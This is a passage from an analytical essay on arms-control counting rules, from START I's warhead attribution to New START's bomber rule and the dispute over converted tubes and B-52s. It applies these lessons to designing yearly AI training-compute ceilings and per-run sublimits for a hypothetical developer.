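The first total comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the second from *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate* (Kristensen, 2009), and the third from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, which reports the first official data under New START. The totals are from different dates. *United States Moves Rapidly Toward New START Warhead Limit* (Kristensen, 2010) reports that the United States had 1,968 deployed warheads by its Moscow Treaty definition at the end of 2009. Some of the drop from 2,126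 to 1,800 was therefore a real withdrawal of warheads.

The Union of Concerned Scientists came closer to isolating the effect of the rules by applying all three sets to roughly the same American forces, which gave counts of 5,916, 2,202 and about 1,762. For Russia, the counts were 3,897, 2,504 and 1,741. Moving from START I's rules to New START's cut the American count by 70% and the Russian count by 55%, before either side removed anything. The American count fell further because American missiles had more empty spaces, which no longer counted under the new rule.

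Assigning a fixed number of warheads to each missile type makes verification easy. Satellites can count silos and submarines, and each side can watch the other's tests, so inspectors need only check occasionally that no missile carries more warheads than its type is assigned. But the total may be far from the number of warheads the missiles actually carry. Counting the warheads on each missile gives a more accurate total and rewards a government for removing them. It also requires inspectors to count at the missile itself, because the number can change overnight. New START allowed up to ten inspections a year that could include such a count.

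Counting a fixed number of warheads for each missile has the second advantage of roughly measuring how many a government could deploy if it filled its missiles, which a count of actual loads does not. Pifer estimated that the United States, having met New START's limit of 1,550 warheads, could go back above 3,000 within months. The treaty's separate limits on launchers and bombers had to address that risk.

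### The dispute over the bomber rule

When the United States and Russia announced New START in March 2010, the White House said its warhead limit was 74% below START I's and 30% below the Moscow Treaty's. Kristensen replied that the treaty lowered the limit without lowering the number of weapons. He called the bomber rule "fake" because it counted each bomber as one warhead, so a base with 22 nuclear-armed B-52s would count as 22 warheads even if it stored hundreds. By his estimate, the rule left out about 450 American warheads and 860 Russian ones, together more than all other nuclear-armed countries possessed. The rule also let a government use the room it saved on bombers to put more warheads on missiles, which arrive much faster.

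Christopher Ford (2010), in *The "New START" Agreement*, worked out an extreme case. The 60 American bombers with nuclear missions counted as 60 warheads but could carry 1,136 (20 on each of 44 B-52s and 16 on each of 16 B-2s). If the United States filled them all and put just one warhead on each of its 786 missiles, it would have 1,922 deployed warheads, well above the nominal limit. He added that this did not worry him much. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* warned that Russia could exploit gaps in the treaty to deploy as many warheads as it could afford. That goes too far, since every bomber also counts toward the limit of 700 deployed delivery vehicles.

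Kristensen's American sources blamed Russia for the rule that counted each bomber as one warhead. They said that the United States had wanted to count actual bomber weapons, but Russia had refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010), a website that tracks Russia's arsenal, doubted that this fully explained the rule. The two governments could have counted each bomber as ten warheads, as START I did for some, without opening any bunkers. Kristensen likewise asked why they chose one if the number had to be arbitrary.

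Defenders of the rule did not claim that it measured bomber weapons well. Obama administration officials said that bombers matter less because they are not suited to a surprise first strike (New York Times article, reprinted in The Hindu, 2010). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that American satellites could still count Russian bombers, and that START I had given the United States years of information about what those bombers could carry. Lewis pointed out that none of the three treaties had counted real bomber loads, so New START was no worse in this respect. He thought the limit of 700 delivery vehicles mattered more than the warhead limit, and estimated that the United States would have to retire or convert about 100 missiles or bombers to meet it.

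Lewis also agreed with the critics that the White House should not have compared the warhead limits of the three treaties, because each treaty counted warheads differently. The critics were right about the percentages, but the treaty still required some real cuts. The defence based on first strikes explains why negotiators might count a bomber as fewer warheads than it could carry, but not why they chose one instead of ten. At ten each, the 60 American bombers alone would have taken up 600 of the 1,550 warheads allowed, which both governments had an interest in avoiding.

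The first official data suggest that the rule hid fewer weapons than Kristensen had feared, at least on the American side. In *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, he calculated that about 144 of the 1,800 American warheads were counted for bombers. Fewer than half of those bombers had nuclear missions, and the rest counted only because they still had some nuclear equipment. He estimated that the bomber bases held 300 or fewer weapons, so the real total was around 1,950, about 150 more than the official one. The gap was this small partly because the rule also counted bombers without nuclear weapons, which offset some of the undercount for armed ones.

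### Charging Developer A for its chips

A regulator would face the same choice with Developer A, the company in the earlier example with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a ceiling of 5 × 10^26 training FLOP a year. The regulator could count each chip as performing a fixed number of operations, as START I counted each missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, or measure how much training the chips actually do.

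| Rule | Charge for each chip per year | Chips Developer A may hold | What the regulator must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | About 16,000 | The number and type of chips |
| 40% utilisation | 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP | About 40,000 | The same, but the 40% must be right |
| Metered training | Whatever the chip does in training | All 100,000 | What every chip does, all year |

Counting chips by peak speed resembles START I's rule for missiles, but it overcounts Developer A more than START I overcounted the Navy. A chip that only answers customers' questions uses as much of the allowance as one that trains models all year.

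Charging each chip at 40% utilisation is closer to the truth but less safe, because a developer can run its chips harder than that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the chips, the task and the software, and that training runs commonly reach about 50%. If Developer A ran 40,000 chips at 50%, it would perform about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, a quarter more than the ceiling, while its declared total stayed at the limit. At 90%, it would perform more than twice the ceiling. The regulator could raise the charge to match 50%, which would cut the permitted number of chips to about 32,000. Like START I's charges, the figure would need a basis that both sides could observe, such as the highest utilisation anyone had shown on similar hardware.

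Metering lets Developer A keep all its chips, but any error in the meter applies to the whole fleet. If the regulator cannot account for 5% of the chips' working hours, Developer A could have used that time for secret training equal to an eighth of the year's ceiling. If Developer A instead had 16,000 chips, each counted as running at peak speed, it would stay within its limit even if the regulator missed everything they did.

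A regulator could also combine the two methods by counting a chip at peak speed unless its owner accepts a meter on it. If Developer A left 10,000 chips without meters, they would use up 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP of its allowance and leave 1.9 × 10^26 for training on the other 90,000. The company would have a strong reason to accept meters, and the regulator would not have to trust any chip it could not measure. Counting chips that serve customers at a nominal rate would be riskier, because it would repeat the bomber rule and software can switch those chips to training within hours.

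### What a training meter has to count

No instrument directly measures how much training a chip has done. Baker and colleagues describe a method they call compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate how much work a data centre's chips did, then check how much of it the owner's declared jobs account for. The remainder may be undeclared work.

The simplest version uses chip-hours, which electricity meters on the servers can help inspectors count. The chip-hours that a declared job explains are

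declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation).

Suppose Developer A declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the regulator assumes 50% utilisation, it will expect the run to take about 56 million chip-hours. If the company's engineers managed only 40%, the run took about 70 million, and the extra 14 million will look suspicious although the developer has done nothing wrong. If the regulator instead assumes 40% and the engineers reach 50%, the regulator will expect 70 million chip-hours for a run that took 56 million, and Developer A can use the spare 14 million to perform another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in secret. Baker and colleagues would set the assumed utilisation high to prevent the second error, and offer honest developers technical help to reach it.

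The paper's second version estimates operations from electricity use. Inspectors would record the power each chip draws, multiply it by the operations the chip performs per unit of energy, and add up the results over time. The energy needed for an operation changes with the task, the number format, the cooling and the age of the chip, so a power reading may fit several different amounts of work. A developer could use this ambiguity to hide work. In a simplified example from the paper, one server can do either 100 FLOP of task A or 200 of task B, and a second server can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer declares the 100-FLOP option on both servers but runs the 200-FLOP options, which lets it show the 200 FLOP it declared and hide another 200. Inspectors could respond by rejecting any declaration that assigns tasks to servers so inefficiently.

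A third version matches each job with its pattern of power use over time. This could help catch a developer whose software has become more efficient than the regulator assumed, but a developer might learn to fake the pattern. All three methods need more research before a regulator could rely on them. Even with precise instruments, the drafters would still have to decide which operations count as training.

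**Duplicated operations.** Chips often repeat a calculation during training because storing the result would use too much memory or fetching it would take longer. Baker and colleagues distinguish "model FLOP", which exclude the repeats, from "hardware FLOP", which include them. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, with two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. A developer that repeats the whole prediction step performs eight. If a limit of 5 × 10^26 applies to hardware FLOP, this developer can do only 3.75 × 10^26 FLOP of useful training. If it applies to model FLOP, the developer can use the full amount, but inspectors need to see enough of the code to know which operations are repeats. The drafters could also cap the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. Banning repeats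 would make the two figures equal, but training would be substantially less efficient.

Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a rule that counts every operation equally makes a developer use up its allowance about twice as fast in the 8-bit format. The drafters could instead count an 8-bit operation as half. Developer A's peak-speed charge would then be the same in both formats, and 16,000 chips would remain safe. But if models trained with 8-bit numbers turn out nearly as good, the discount would almost double the useful training that the ceiling permits. START I's discount for bombers likewise made the count lower than the number of weapons.

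**Failed runs.** A failed run still uses compute, and the developer learns from it what not to try again. If failed runs didn't count toward the limit, Developer A could stop a run shortly before the end, declare it a failure and start a "new" run from the saved parameters. Counting operations when the chips perform them prevents this. The drafters might still subtract a small amount for work lost in a hardware crash, if the logs show that the developer went back to an earlier saved copy and repeated the same steps.

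**Reinforcement learning.** In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Making an attempt is the same kind of computation as answering a customer. By the rule of thumb above, it takes two operations per parameter for each token, while learning from an attempt takes six. If the model makes ten attempts of equal length and learns from only one, the attempts use 20 units of compute and the learning uses 6. A rule that counted only changes to the parameters would miss more than three-quarters of the compute, so the attempts and the scoring have to count as well.

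**Synthetic data.** Developers also use one model to write text, code or worked solutions and then train another model on them. While the first model is generating this data, this too looks just like serving customers, and the company may not yet have decided how to use the output. A workable rule would add the compute used for generation to the developer's total when it first trains on the data, even if the data was generated the year before. Inspectors would then have to know where training data came from. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the program that produced a dataset, but they warn that reliably tracing the dataset's origins may be difficult. If a developer buys data from another company, the rule would also have to specify whose total includes the compute.

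The last two cases are hard because they blur the line between training a model and using it. The drafters could avoid some of the difficulty by counting every operation as training unless Developer A showed that the operation had served an outside customer and that the company had not used the output for training. START I similarly counted a silo as full until its owner had destroyed it. This rule would overstate the training done by a developer that uses its own models for accounting or translation, but inspectors would no longer have to work out the purpose of every job inside the company.

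## How much freedom to mix to allow

Counting rules determine how much each missile or chip adds to a total, but the parties still have to decide whether to allow every mix within that total. For about twenty years, arms negotiators placed sublimits on the weapons they feared most, such as very large missiles and land-based missiles with MIRVs. They dropped these sublimits only after the Cold War. Parties to a compute ceiling would likewise have to decide whether to also limit the size of the largest training run.

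### How the sublimits came and went

The only exchange SALT I allowed was trading older launchers for new submarine tubes. A government could not give up tubes to build new silos, and the text of the agreement, *1972 SALT I* (1972), also forbids converting silos for light missiles into silos for modern heavy ones.

Only the Soviet Union seems to have used the exchange. In June 1979 the two governments declared their forces in a memorandum that the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces. The Soviet Union had 950 submarine missile tubes, the most SALT I allowed, and 1,398 ICBM launchers, 220 fewer than in 1972. The United States had 656 tubes and 1,054 ICBM launchers, the same as in 1972.

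| Agreement | Total for each side | Sublimits |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | None | Separate caps on silos and submarine tubes; no new heavy-missile silos |
| Vladivostok | 2,400 delivery vehicles | 1,320 missiles with MIRVs |
| SALT II | 2,400 delivery vehicles, later 2,250 | 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles; 1,200 MIRVed missiles; 820 MIRVed ICBMs; a freeze on heavy ICBM launchers |
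| START I | 1,600 delivery vehicles; 6,000 warheads | 154 heavy ICBMs; 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, of which 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs |
| START II | 3,000–3,500 warheads | 1,700–1,750 warheads on SLBMs; none on MIRVed ICBMs or heavy ICBMs |
| Moscow Treaty | 1,700–2,200 warheads | None |
| New START | 1,550 warheads; 700 deployed delivery vehicles; 800 launchers and bombers | None on any kind of weapon |

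SALT II's sublimits were nested, and the text in the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) lets each party choose its mix within each of them. A government could put all 1,200 of its MIRVed missiles on submarines, but it could put only 820 in silos and had to put the other 380 at sea or forgo them. It could also have 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles on top of the full 1,200 MIRVed missiles, but it had to give up one missile for each further bomber.

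Neither country had to give up any MIRVed missiles to meet these sublimits. At the signing, the United States had 1,046 launchers for MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union had 752, so both could keep building. The Soviet Union had added 48 in the previous seven and a half months. Only the overall total required cuts. To reach 2,250 delivery vehicles, the Soviet Union had to remove 254 and the United States 33.

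START I's sublimits were tighter. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union promised in a side letter to eliminate 22 launchers for its SS-18 heavy missile every year for seven years. That would halve the force to 154 missiles, which at ten warheads each would use all 1,540 warheads allowed on heavy missiles. The treaty also limited missile warheads to 4,900 of the 6,000 total, leaving the other 1,100 for bombers only, which the counting rules already favoured.

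The limit on mobile missiles was a compromise. The Soviet Union had begun to deploy one ICBM on trucks and another, with ten warheads, on trains. American negotiators wanted to ban such missiles because the United States could not find and target them in a war and might not be able to count them in peacetime. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the Soviet Union refused, and the two sides agreed to limit mobile missiles to 1,100 warheads in total. They also allowed each side no more than 250 spare missiles and 110 spare launchers, to limit how many it could bring out of storage.

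START II, a 1993 treaty between the United States and Russia that never took effect, went furthest in restricting the mix of forces. It would have left each side with no heavy ICBMs and no ICBMs carrying more than one warhead. Russia could still have kept up to 90 of its heavy-missile silos by putting smaller, single-warhead missiles in them, and up to 105 missiles of another type by taking five warheads off each. The limit of 1,750 submarine warheads mattered more to the United States, whose submarine missiles still counted as carrying 3,264 warheads under START I's rules in 2009. Each side would thus have given up part of the forces it was strongest in.

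### First strikes and throw-weight

The strategic case for sublimits is that two arsenals with equal totals can differ greatly in how much reason they give either side to strike first. An enemy knows where a missile in a silo is and can reach it in about half an hour. If the missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all ten by using two, and so has a reason to fire first. The owner knows this too, and in a crisis has a reason to launch before the missiles are lost. If the missile carries only one warhead, the attacker uses two warheads to destroy one, which leaves it worse off. Submarines at sea are hard to find and bombers are too slow for a surprise attack, so both give less reason to strike first.

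Vladivostok's one sublimit did little about this. In *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975), the legal scholars Firmage and Henry calculated that by 1985 the Soviet Union could put MIRVs on 1,320 of its 1,410 silo-based missiles. That would give it 6,700 or more warheads on land instead of 1,410, enough in their view to threaten American silos. They saw two solutions. The United States could build bigger missiles of its own, which would restart the arms race, or both sides could phase out land-based missiles and allow more on submarines, which they preferred. START II later adopted a milder version of the second solution that kept single-warhead ICBMs.

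Their other complaint was about throw-weight. Soviet ICBMs could lift far more than American ones, so equal numbers of missiles would permit very unequal numbers of warheads. SALT II allowed each side 820 MIRVed ICBMs. If the Soviet Union had filled its 820 places with 308 heavy missiles carrying ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s carrying six each, it would have had 6,152 warheads on them. If the United States had filled its places with Minuteman IIIs, which it deployed with three warheads each, it would have had 2,460.

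The disparity was real, but SALT II did more to limit it than critics of a plain total might suggest. Without the 820 sublimit, the Soviet Union could have put all 1,200 of its permitted MIRVed missiles in silos. Loaded in the same way, with SS-19s in the extra silos, they would have carried 8,432 warheads, so the sublimit lowered the possible total by 2,280. SALT II also barred both sides from putting more re-entry vehicles on an existing type of ICBM than they had already tested on it, and from switching to lighter re-entry vehicles. This stopped the Soviet Union from using its missiles' spare lifting power to add warheads. The United States could still develop one new light ICBM with up to ten warheads.

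The critics' comparison also left out submarine-launched missiles. In 1979 the United States had 496 submarine launchers for MIRVed missiles, and the Soviet Union had 144. Firmage and Henry acknowledged that the American lead in warheads balanced the Soviet lead in throw-weight, but they expected Soviet MIRVs to erase the American lead. Their argument is strongest as a warning about silos, because its claim about the overall balance depended on how fast each side built, which nobody could know in 1975.

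Defining the dangerous class was also difficult. SALT II called an ICBM "heavy" if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM then in service, the Soviet SS-19. This put the threshold just above a missile that one side already had, so the freeze did not cover it. The treaty also limited increases in silo volume to 32%, since a larger silo can hold a larger missile.

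### The case for plain totals

An equal total was attractive partly because equality in each kind of weapon would have required such large changes to both forces. In 1979 the United States had 573 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union had 156. Cutting every category to the smaller side's figure would have meant scrapping 417 American bombers, 344 Soviet ICBM launchers and 294 Soviet submarine tubes. Under an equal total, each country could keep most of a force that had taken decades and enormous sums to build.

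A plain total also lets a country change its plans. In May 2010 President Barack Obama's administration sent the Senate a plan for up to 420 ICBMs, 240 SLBMs and 60 bombers, which was 20 more than New START's limit of 700 deployed delivery vehicles. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told senators that the final mix did not have to be settled yet, because the treaty gave the United States seven years to reach the limit. The Pentagon chose 400 ICBMs in 2014. Several members of Congress wanted to keep all 450 silos, and the Air Force could do so by leaving 50 empty. The empty silos counted toward the treaty's limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, but not toward the limit of 700. If the treaty had included a sublimit on silos, the United States would have had to take the question up with Russia.

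Sublimits can also outlast the reasons for them. By the time of New START, the United States had spent 15 years counting Russia's mobile missiles as they entered and left service. The Soviet Union had built dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, while Russia was adding fewer than ten. The fear that crews would reload mobile launchers during a nuclear war had come to look far-fetched. Russia complained that the restrictions were one-sided, since only Russia had mobile missiles, and argued that missiles an enemy cannot easily target make a first strike less tempting. The United States agreed, although the difficulty of targeting mobile missiles had worried its negotiators in the 1980s.

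According to the Congressional Research Service, the later treaties had no sublimits on kinds of weapon because governments worried less about Cold War models of stability and the United States wanted flexibility for its own forces. Neither reason refutes the earlier case for sublimits. The argument for limiting MIRVs in silos would apply again if governments came to fear a first strike as they once did.

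### Two ways to fill the same totals

On 1 March 2022, the United States declared 1,515 warheads on 686 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia declared 1,474 on 526 (Federation of American Scientists, *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance*, 2022). Both were close to New START's limit of 1,550 warheads. But the United States was only 14 below the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while Russia was 174 below it. The United States averaged 2.2 warheads per missile or bomber, and Russia averaged 2.8. Russia made up for having fewer missiles by building new ones that could carry more warheads.

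Russia's published declarations gave only totals, so its forces by type have to be estimated. The American column below uses official data for September 2020 from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023). The Russian column uses estimates for January 2026 from *Current status* (2026), a page on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The Russian bomber figure is the estimated total minus the missiles.

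| Deployed force | United States, 2020 | Russia, 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 397, with 397 warheads | 310, with about 930 warheads |
| SLBMs | 230, with 1,012 warheads | 208, with about 544 warheads |
| Heavy bombers | 48, counted as 48 warheads | About 57, counted as one warhead each |
| All | 675, with 1,457 warheads | 575, with about 1,530 warheads |

The United States kept 69% of its counted warheads on submarines and 27% on land. Russia kept an estimated 36% at sea and 61% on land. By 2015 the United States had cut every Minuteman III to a single warhead, partly to meet the treaty's total and partly because American planners considered single-warhead missiles more stabilising. It had in effect adopted START II's ban unilaterally. Russia instead built the Yars, an ICBM with several warheads, and now has about 220 of them, all of which START II would have prohibited.

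It is hard to say whether that made the world more dangerous. START II's drafters feared multiple warheads on land-based missiles because those missiles were vulnerable to attack. Around 180 of the Yars missiles are on trucks, which makes them much less vulnerable, since an attacker can't count on destroying them as it might destroy missiles in silos. START I's sublimit of 1,100 warheads on mobile missiles would not have stopped them either. If each Yars carries the same load, Russia's mobile missiles have only roughly 700 warheads.

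### A yearly total and a limit on the largest run

Developer A, from the earlier examples, has 100,000 H100-equivalents, which can perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. Suppose a regulator bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and sets no other limit. Developer A can then train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP about every 26 days, or 13 models in a year. Every run is lawful, but together they use 1.17 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the yearly ceiling of 5 × 10^26 in the earlier examples. If the company doubles its chips, it can train 27 such models a year.

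Now suppose the regulator sets only the yearly ceiling. Developer A has to stop at 5 × 10^26 FLOP however many chips it buys, but it can use the whole allowance to train one model. That run would be five times the per-run threshold.

| Rule | Largest single run | Training in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No run above 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 1.17 × 10^27 in 13 runs, and more with more chips |
| No more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
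| Both | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |

With both limits, Developer A needs at least five runs to use up its allowance, much as a government under SALT II needed submarines to deploy all 1,200 of the MIRVed missiles it was allowed. The developer could still choose five large runs, fifty runs of 10^25 FLOP, or two large runs and many experiments. The total also covers those experiments, which a per-run threshold ignores, so ten thousand runs of 10^22 FLOP would use a fifth of the year's allowance.

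The combination would fail against a developer that chains its runs, since five runs of 10^26 FLOP could all go into one model. If the drafters respond by adding up the stages of each model's training, that count has to carry over from year to year, even though the yearly total can reset each January. Otherwise the developer could add another 10^26 FLOP to the model every year.

Even then, a developer could get some of the benefit of a larger run by other means. It could train five models, each specialised in a different field, and write software that sends each question to the most suitable one. Or it could use four models as teacher models, which generate training material for a fifth. The fifth model's own run would be within the sublimit, but the four teacher models would have taken another 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The drafters could count that training towards the fifth model's sublimit,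 but then one widely used teacher model could push every model trained on its output over the limit. Counting only the compute used to generate the material seems more workable, although it leaves most of the teacher models' training uncounted.

The argument for this sublimit is also less certain than the one about silos, which rests on simple arithmetic: an attacker can use two warheads to destroy ten. A limit on the largest run assumes that the most dangerous system will come from the most compute, and that link weakens as methods improve. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the sublimit would have to fall from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years to keep the same model out of reach. Someone who worries mainly about the overall speed of AI research would get more from lowering the yearly total.

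A sublimit on large runs could also be as lopsided as the one on mobile missiles. Suppose a rival, Developer B, has the same yearly ceiling but never trains a model with more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP and uses the rest for experiments. The sublimit would not affect Developer B but would rule out Developer A's preferred way of working. If the two companies were in different countries, Developer A's government would probably want something in return, such as a sublimit on experiments. START II paired its limits this way, with Russia giving up more on land and the United States more at sea. The AI Futures Project's proposal sets minimum shares for customers and safety research instead of singling out large runs, and leaves a company free to divide the remainder.

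The mobile-missile limit suggests that a sublimit can also cap the items that are hardest to count, whether or not they are the most dangerous. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts groups of up to 16 H100s from monitoring. A thousand such groups would hold 16,000 chips, which at peak speed could use up Developer A's entire yearly allowance. Training across scattered groups would be slower, because the chips would have to exchange results over long distances. A regulator could remove most of the risk by capping how many chips one developer may keep in such groups. With a cap of 1,000, those chips could add at most 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP a year, about 6% of the ceiling.

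## Deciding whose total an item belongs to, and when it enters or leaves

Each party's ceiling applies only to its own weapons, so the parties need to know who owns each weapon, when a new one starts to count, and what its owner must do before it stops counting. Ownership became a problem within months of the signing of START I, because the Soviet Union, one of the two parties, broke up.

### One limit for four governments

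When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. If each of the four states had claimed START I's limit of 6,000 warheads, their combined limit would have quadrupled. If Russia alone had inherited the treaty, it would not have covered the weapons in the other three.

The four states and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol in May 1992. It made the four jointly responsible for the single Soviet limit and left them to agree on how to meet it. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. In separate letters, they promised to eliminate all the strategic weapons on their territory within seven years. If all three did so, the four states would not need to divide the limit.

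Ukraine almost kept part of its arsenal. It had 176 ICBMs with 1,240 warheads, about a fifth of the warheads START I allowed the four Soviet successor states together. In November 1993 its parliament approved START I but rejected the Lisbon Protocol's commitment to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and offered to give up only 36% of its delivery vehicles and 42% of its warheads. The protocol had no rule for deciding whose share of the limit the remaining weapons would count against. Russia would not bring START I into force until the other three states had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the dispute also delayed American reductions. Ukraine gave way in 1994 in return for security assurances and reactor fuel, and START I took effect that December, more than three years after it was signed. New START's preamble lists all four successor states among those that carried out START I.

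The shared limit helped Russia in one respect. Of the 154 heavy missiles that the Soviet side had to give up, 104 were in Kazakhstan, so Russia had to retire only 50 of its own.

### American missiles on British submarines

Britain buys its Trident missiles from the United States, fits them with its own warheads and carries them on its own submarines. Article XIII of New START bans both parties from transferring strategic arms to anyone else, since a party could otherwise avoid its limit by placing missiles with an ally. The article exempts "patterns of cooperation" that existed when the parties signed. It doesn't name any country, but the British arrangement is the obvious example.

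A Trident missile on a British submarine therefore did not count toward anyone's total. Britain's four submarines have 16 tubes each. If the treaty had counted those 64 tubes as American, the United States would have been well over the limit of 800 launchers and bombers. When President Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty, he said any return to the subject would have to take account of British and French weapons.

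New START avoided such questions for the parties' own weapons by barring each side from basing them abroad. Submarines could still visit foreign ports, and bombers could go abroad temporarily if their owner notified the other side.

### When a weapon begins to count

New START defined the moment when each kind of weapon became subject to the treaty. A missile or mobile launcher became subject when it first left the factory, and a silo when its door was first installed and closed. A submarine tube became subject when the submarine was first launched, and a bomber when its airframe first left the assembly building.

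An item could be subject to the treaty without counting toward a limit. A new silo counted toward the limit of 800 as soon as its door closed, but a new missile did not count toward any limit until crews put it in a launcher. The number of spare missiles was not limited, but they could be kept only at certain kinds of facility, such as storage depots and test ranges, and each trip between facilities could take no more than 30 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, a spare missile at an unlisted location would have been a violation in itself.

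Two presumptions stopped an owner from keeping a missile out of its total by arguing that there was no missile. Some missiles travel in sealed canisters. Once a canister had left the factory with a missile inside, the treaty treated the canister as still containing the missile until the owner launched it or removed it for elimination. For missiles stored in pieces, the first stage counted as the whole missile.

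### How a weapon leaves the count

An owner could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by eliminating (wrecking) it or by converting it so that it could no longer use nuclear weapons. New START made both much cheaper than START I had.

| Item | Elimination under START I | Elimination under New START |
|---|---|---|
| Silo | Excavate to 8 metres or blast to 6 metres | The same, or fill it with debris and gravel, or use another method the owner devises |
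| Mobile launcher | Cut off the launching gear, halve its frame and shorten the vehicle | Cut off the launching gear; the owner may repaint and reuse the vehicle |
| Submarine tubes | Remove the submarine's whole missile section, or cut out the tubes and halve them | Remove the hatches, their fairings and any gas generators, which push the missile out |
| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail, detach the wings and cut the body in two | Make one cut, through a wing, the tail or the body |

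Missiles could also leave the total by being used up. In 2024, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States removed six Minuteman III missiles: three in test launches, two by firing their engines on the ground and one by the treaty's elimination procedure.

The other side could check a conversion or elimination by satellite and inspection. For the first converted item of each type, the owner also had to hold an exhibition to show what had changed. The other side could watch, but the Congressional Research Service reads the rules as giving it no right to reject the method.

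This worked smoothly for two groups of American weapons. New START left out the four submarines that the Navy had refitted for conventional cruise missiles, provided that the United States exhibited each one within three years. Russian inspectors visiting a submarine base could also re-inspect any of the four in port, up to six times over the treaty's life and no more than twice for any one submarine. The United States removed its B-1 bombers from the count after exhibiting the feature that distinguished the non-nuclear version. In both cases, it had converted the whole submarine or the whole type of aircraft.

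### The dispute over tubes and B-52s

The United States also disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 other Trident submarines, 56 in all, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to conventional use. These submarines still carried nuclear missiles, and other B-52Hs still had nuclear missions. Kristensen (2017) reported in *New START Data* that the changes to bombers and submarines had brought the United States down to 800 launchers and bombers for the first time.

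When the limits took effect in February 2018, Russia announced that it could not confirm the conversions. It also objected to the exclusion of four silos for training crews, which the United States did not count because it said they could not launch a missile. Counting all 101 disputed items would have raised the American total to 901, above the limit of 800. The United States would still have met the limit of 700 on deployed missiles and bombers, because it had 652 at the time and could have counted all 41 disputed bombers as deployed without exceeding 700.

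The United States had removed parts from each tube on the submarines and fixed a steel cover over the top. *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton 2020), which proposes a follow-on treaty, describes two Russian complaints: the Navy could easily remove the cover, and inspectors could not see whether the tube under it was able to hold or launch a missile. The United States was unwilling to let inspectors verify that the parts were gone.

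The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019) quotes a December 2018 letter from Russia to American lawmakers that lists the changes to the bombers. Technicians had removed an interconnection box, cable connectors and the switch that enables nuclear weapons, fitted a plate to block a new switch, and capped the loose wires. Russian inspectors had seen the first converted bomber by the end of 2015. They doubted that they could verify the same changes on the other 40, and feared that the Air Force could quickly put the parts back. The bombers also kept the attachment points for nuclear weapons, because conventional weapons use the same ones. Russia wanted the bombers moved to bases with no nuclear facilities, but the United States refused.

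The United States replied that New START does not require a conversion to be irreversible, and that Russia could use its regular inspections to check that nobody had undone one. It also offered a cabinet-level written promise not to convert the bombers back, and a closer look at the steel covers. Russia called the offers a step in the right direction but asked for more.

The wording of the treaty supports the American position on reversibility and the Russian one on confirmation. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Treaty Data Shows Treaty Keeping Lid On Strategic Nukes* agrees that irreversibility was not required. But the protocol also required the owner to convert a weapon in a way that let the other side confirm the result, and a cover that hides the inside of a tube makes that difficult. Vaddi and Acton think the United States acted in good faith and would probably have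 raised the same objections in Russia's place. The US Senate had prepared to do so in its 2010 resolution approving the treaty, which required a yearly report on any Russian conversion that "remains ambiguous".

Russia's complaint about the bombers was weaker. Vaddi and Acton point out that Russia's demand for separate bases went beyond what the treaty required, and they read the demand as a tacit admission that no change to the aircraft would have satisfied Russia.

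In March 2019 Russia's ambassador in Washington said his government would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States dealt with these complaints. The two governments extended it in early 2021 anyway. That spring the Russian news agency TASS still carried the foreign ministry's statement that the American figure of 800 depended on the "unilateral exclusion" of the 56 tubes and 41 bombers.

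Vaddi and Acton propose making the tubes too short or too narrow for a missile and letting inspectors look inside from above. The Navy had already done this on the four cruise-missile submarines, and Russia had accepted it. Vaddi and Acton's follow-on treaty would require the United States to convert the 56 tubes again by this method, and would let inspectors see every converted tube, instead of just one, on a submarine they chose to inspect.

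The existing B-52H conversions would be accepted, and bases and records would be used to distinguish nuclear from non-nuclear bombers in the future. Each side would declare every new heavy bomber nuclear or non-nuclear before deploying it, and would have to keep non-nuclear ones at bases without nuclear facilities. An owner could later redeclare a non-nuclear bomber as nuclear, which would add it to the owner's total, but could never redeclare a nuclear bomber as non-nuclear.

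### Weapons that fit no definition

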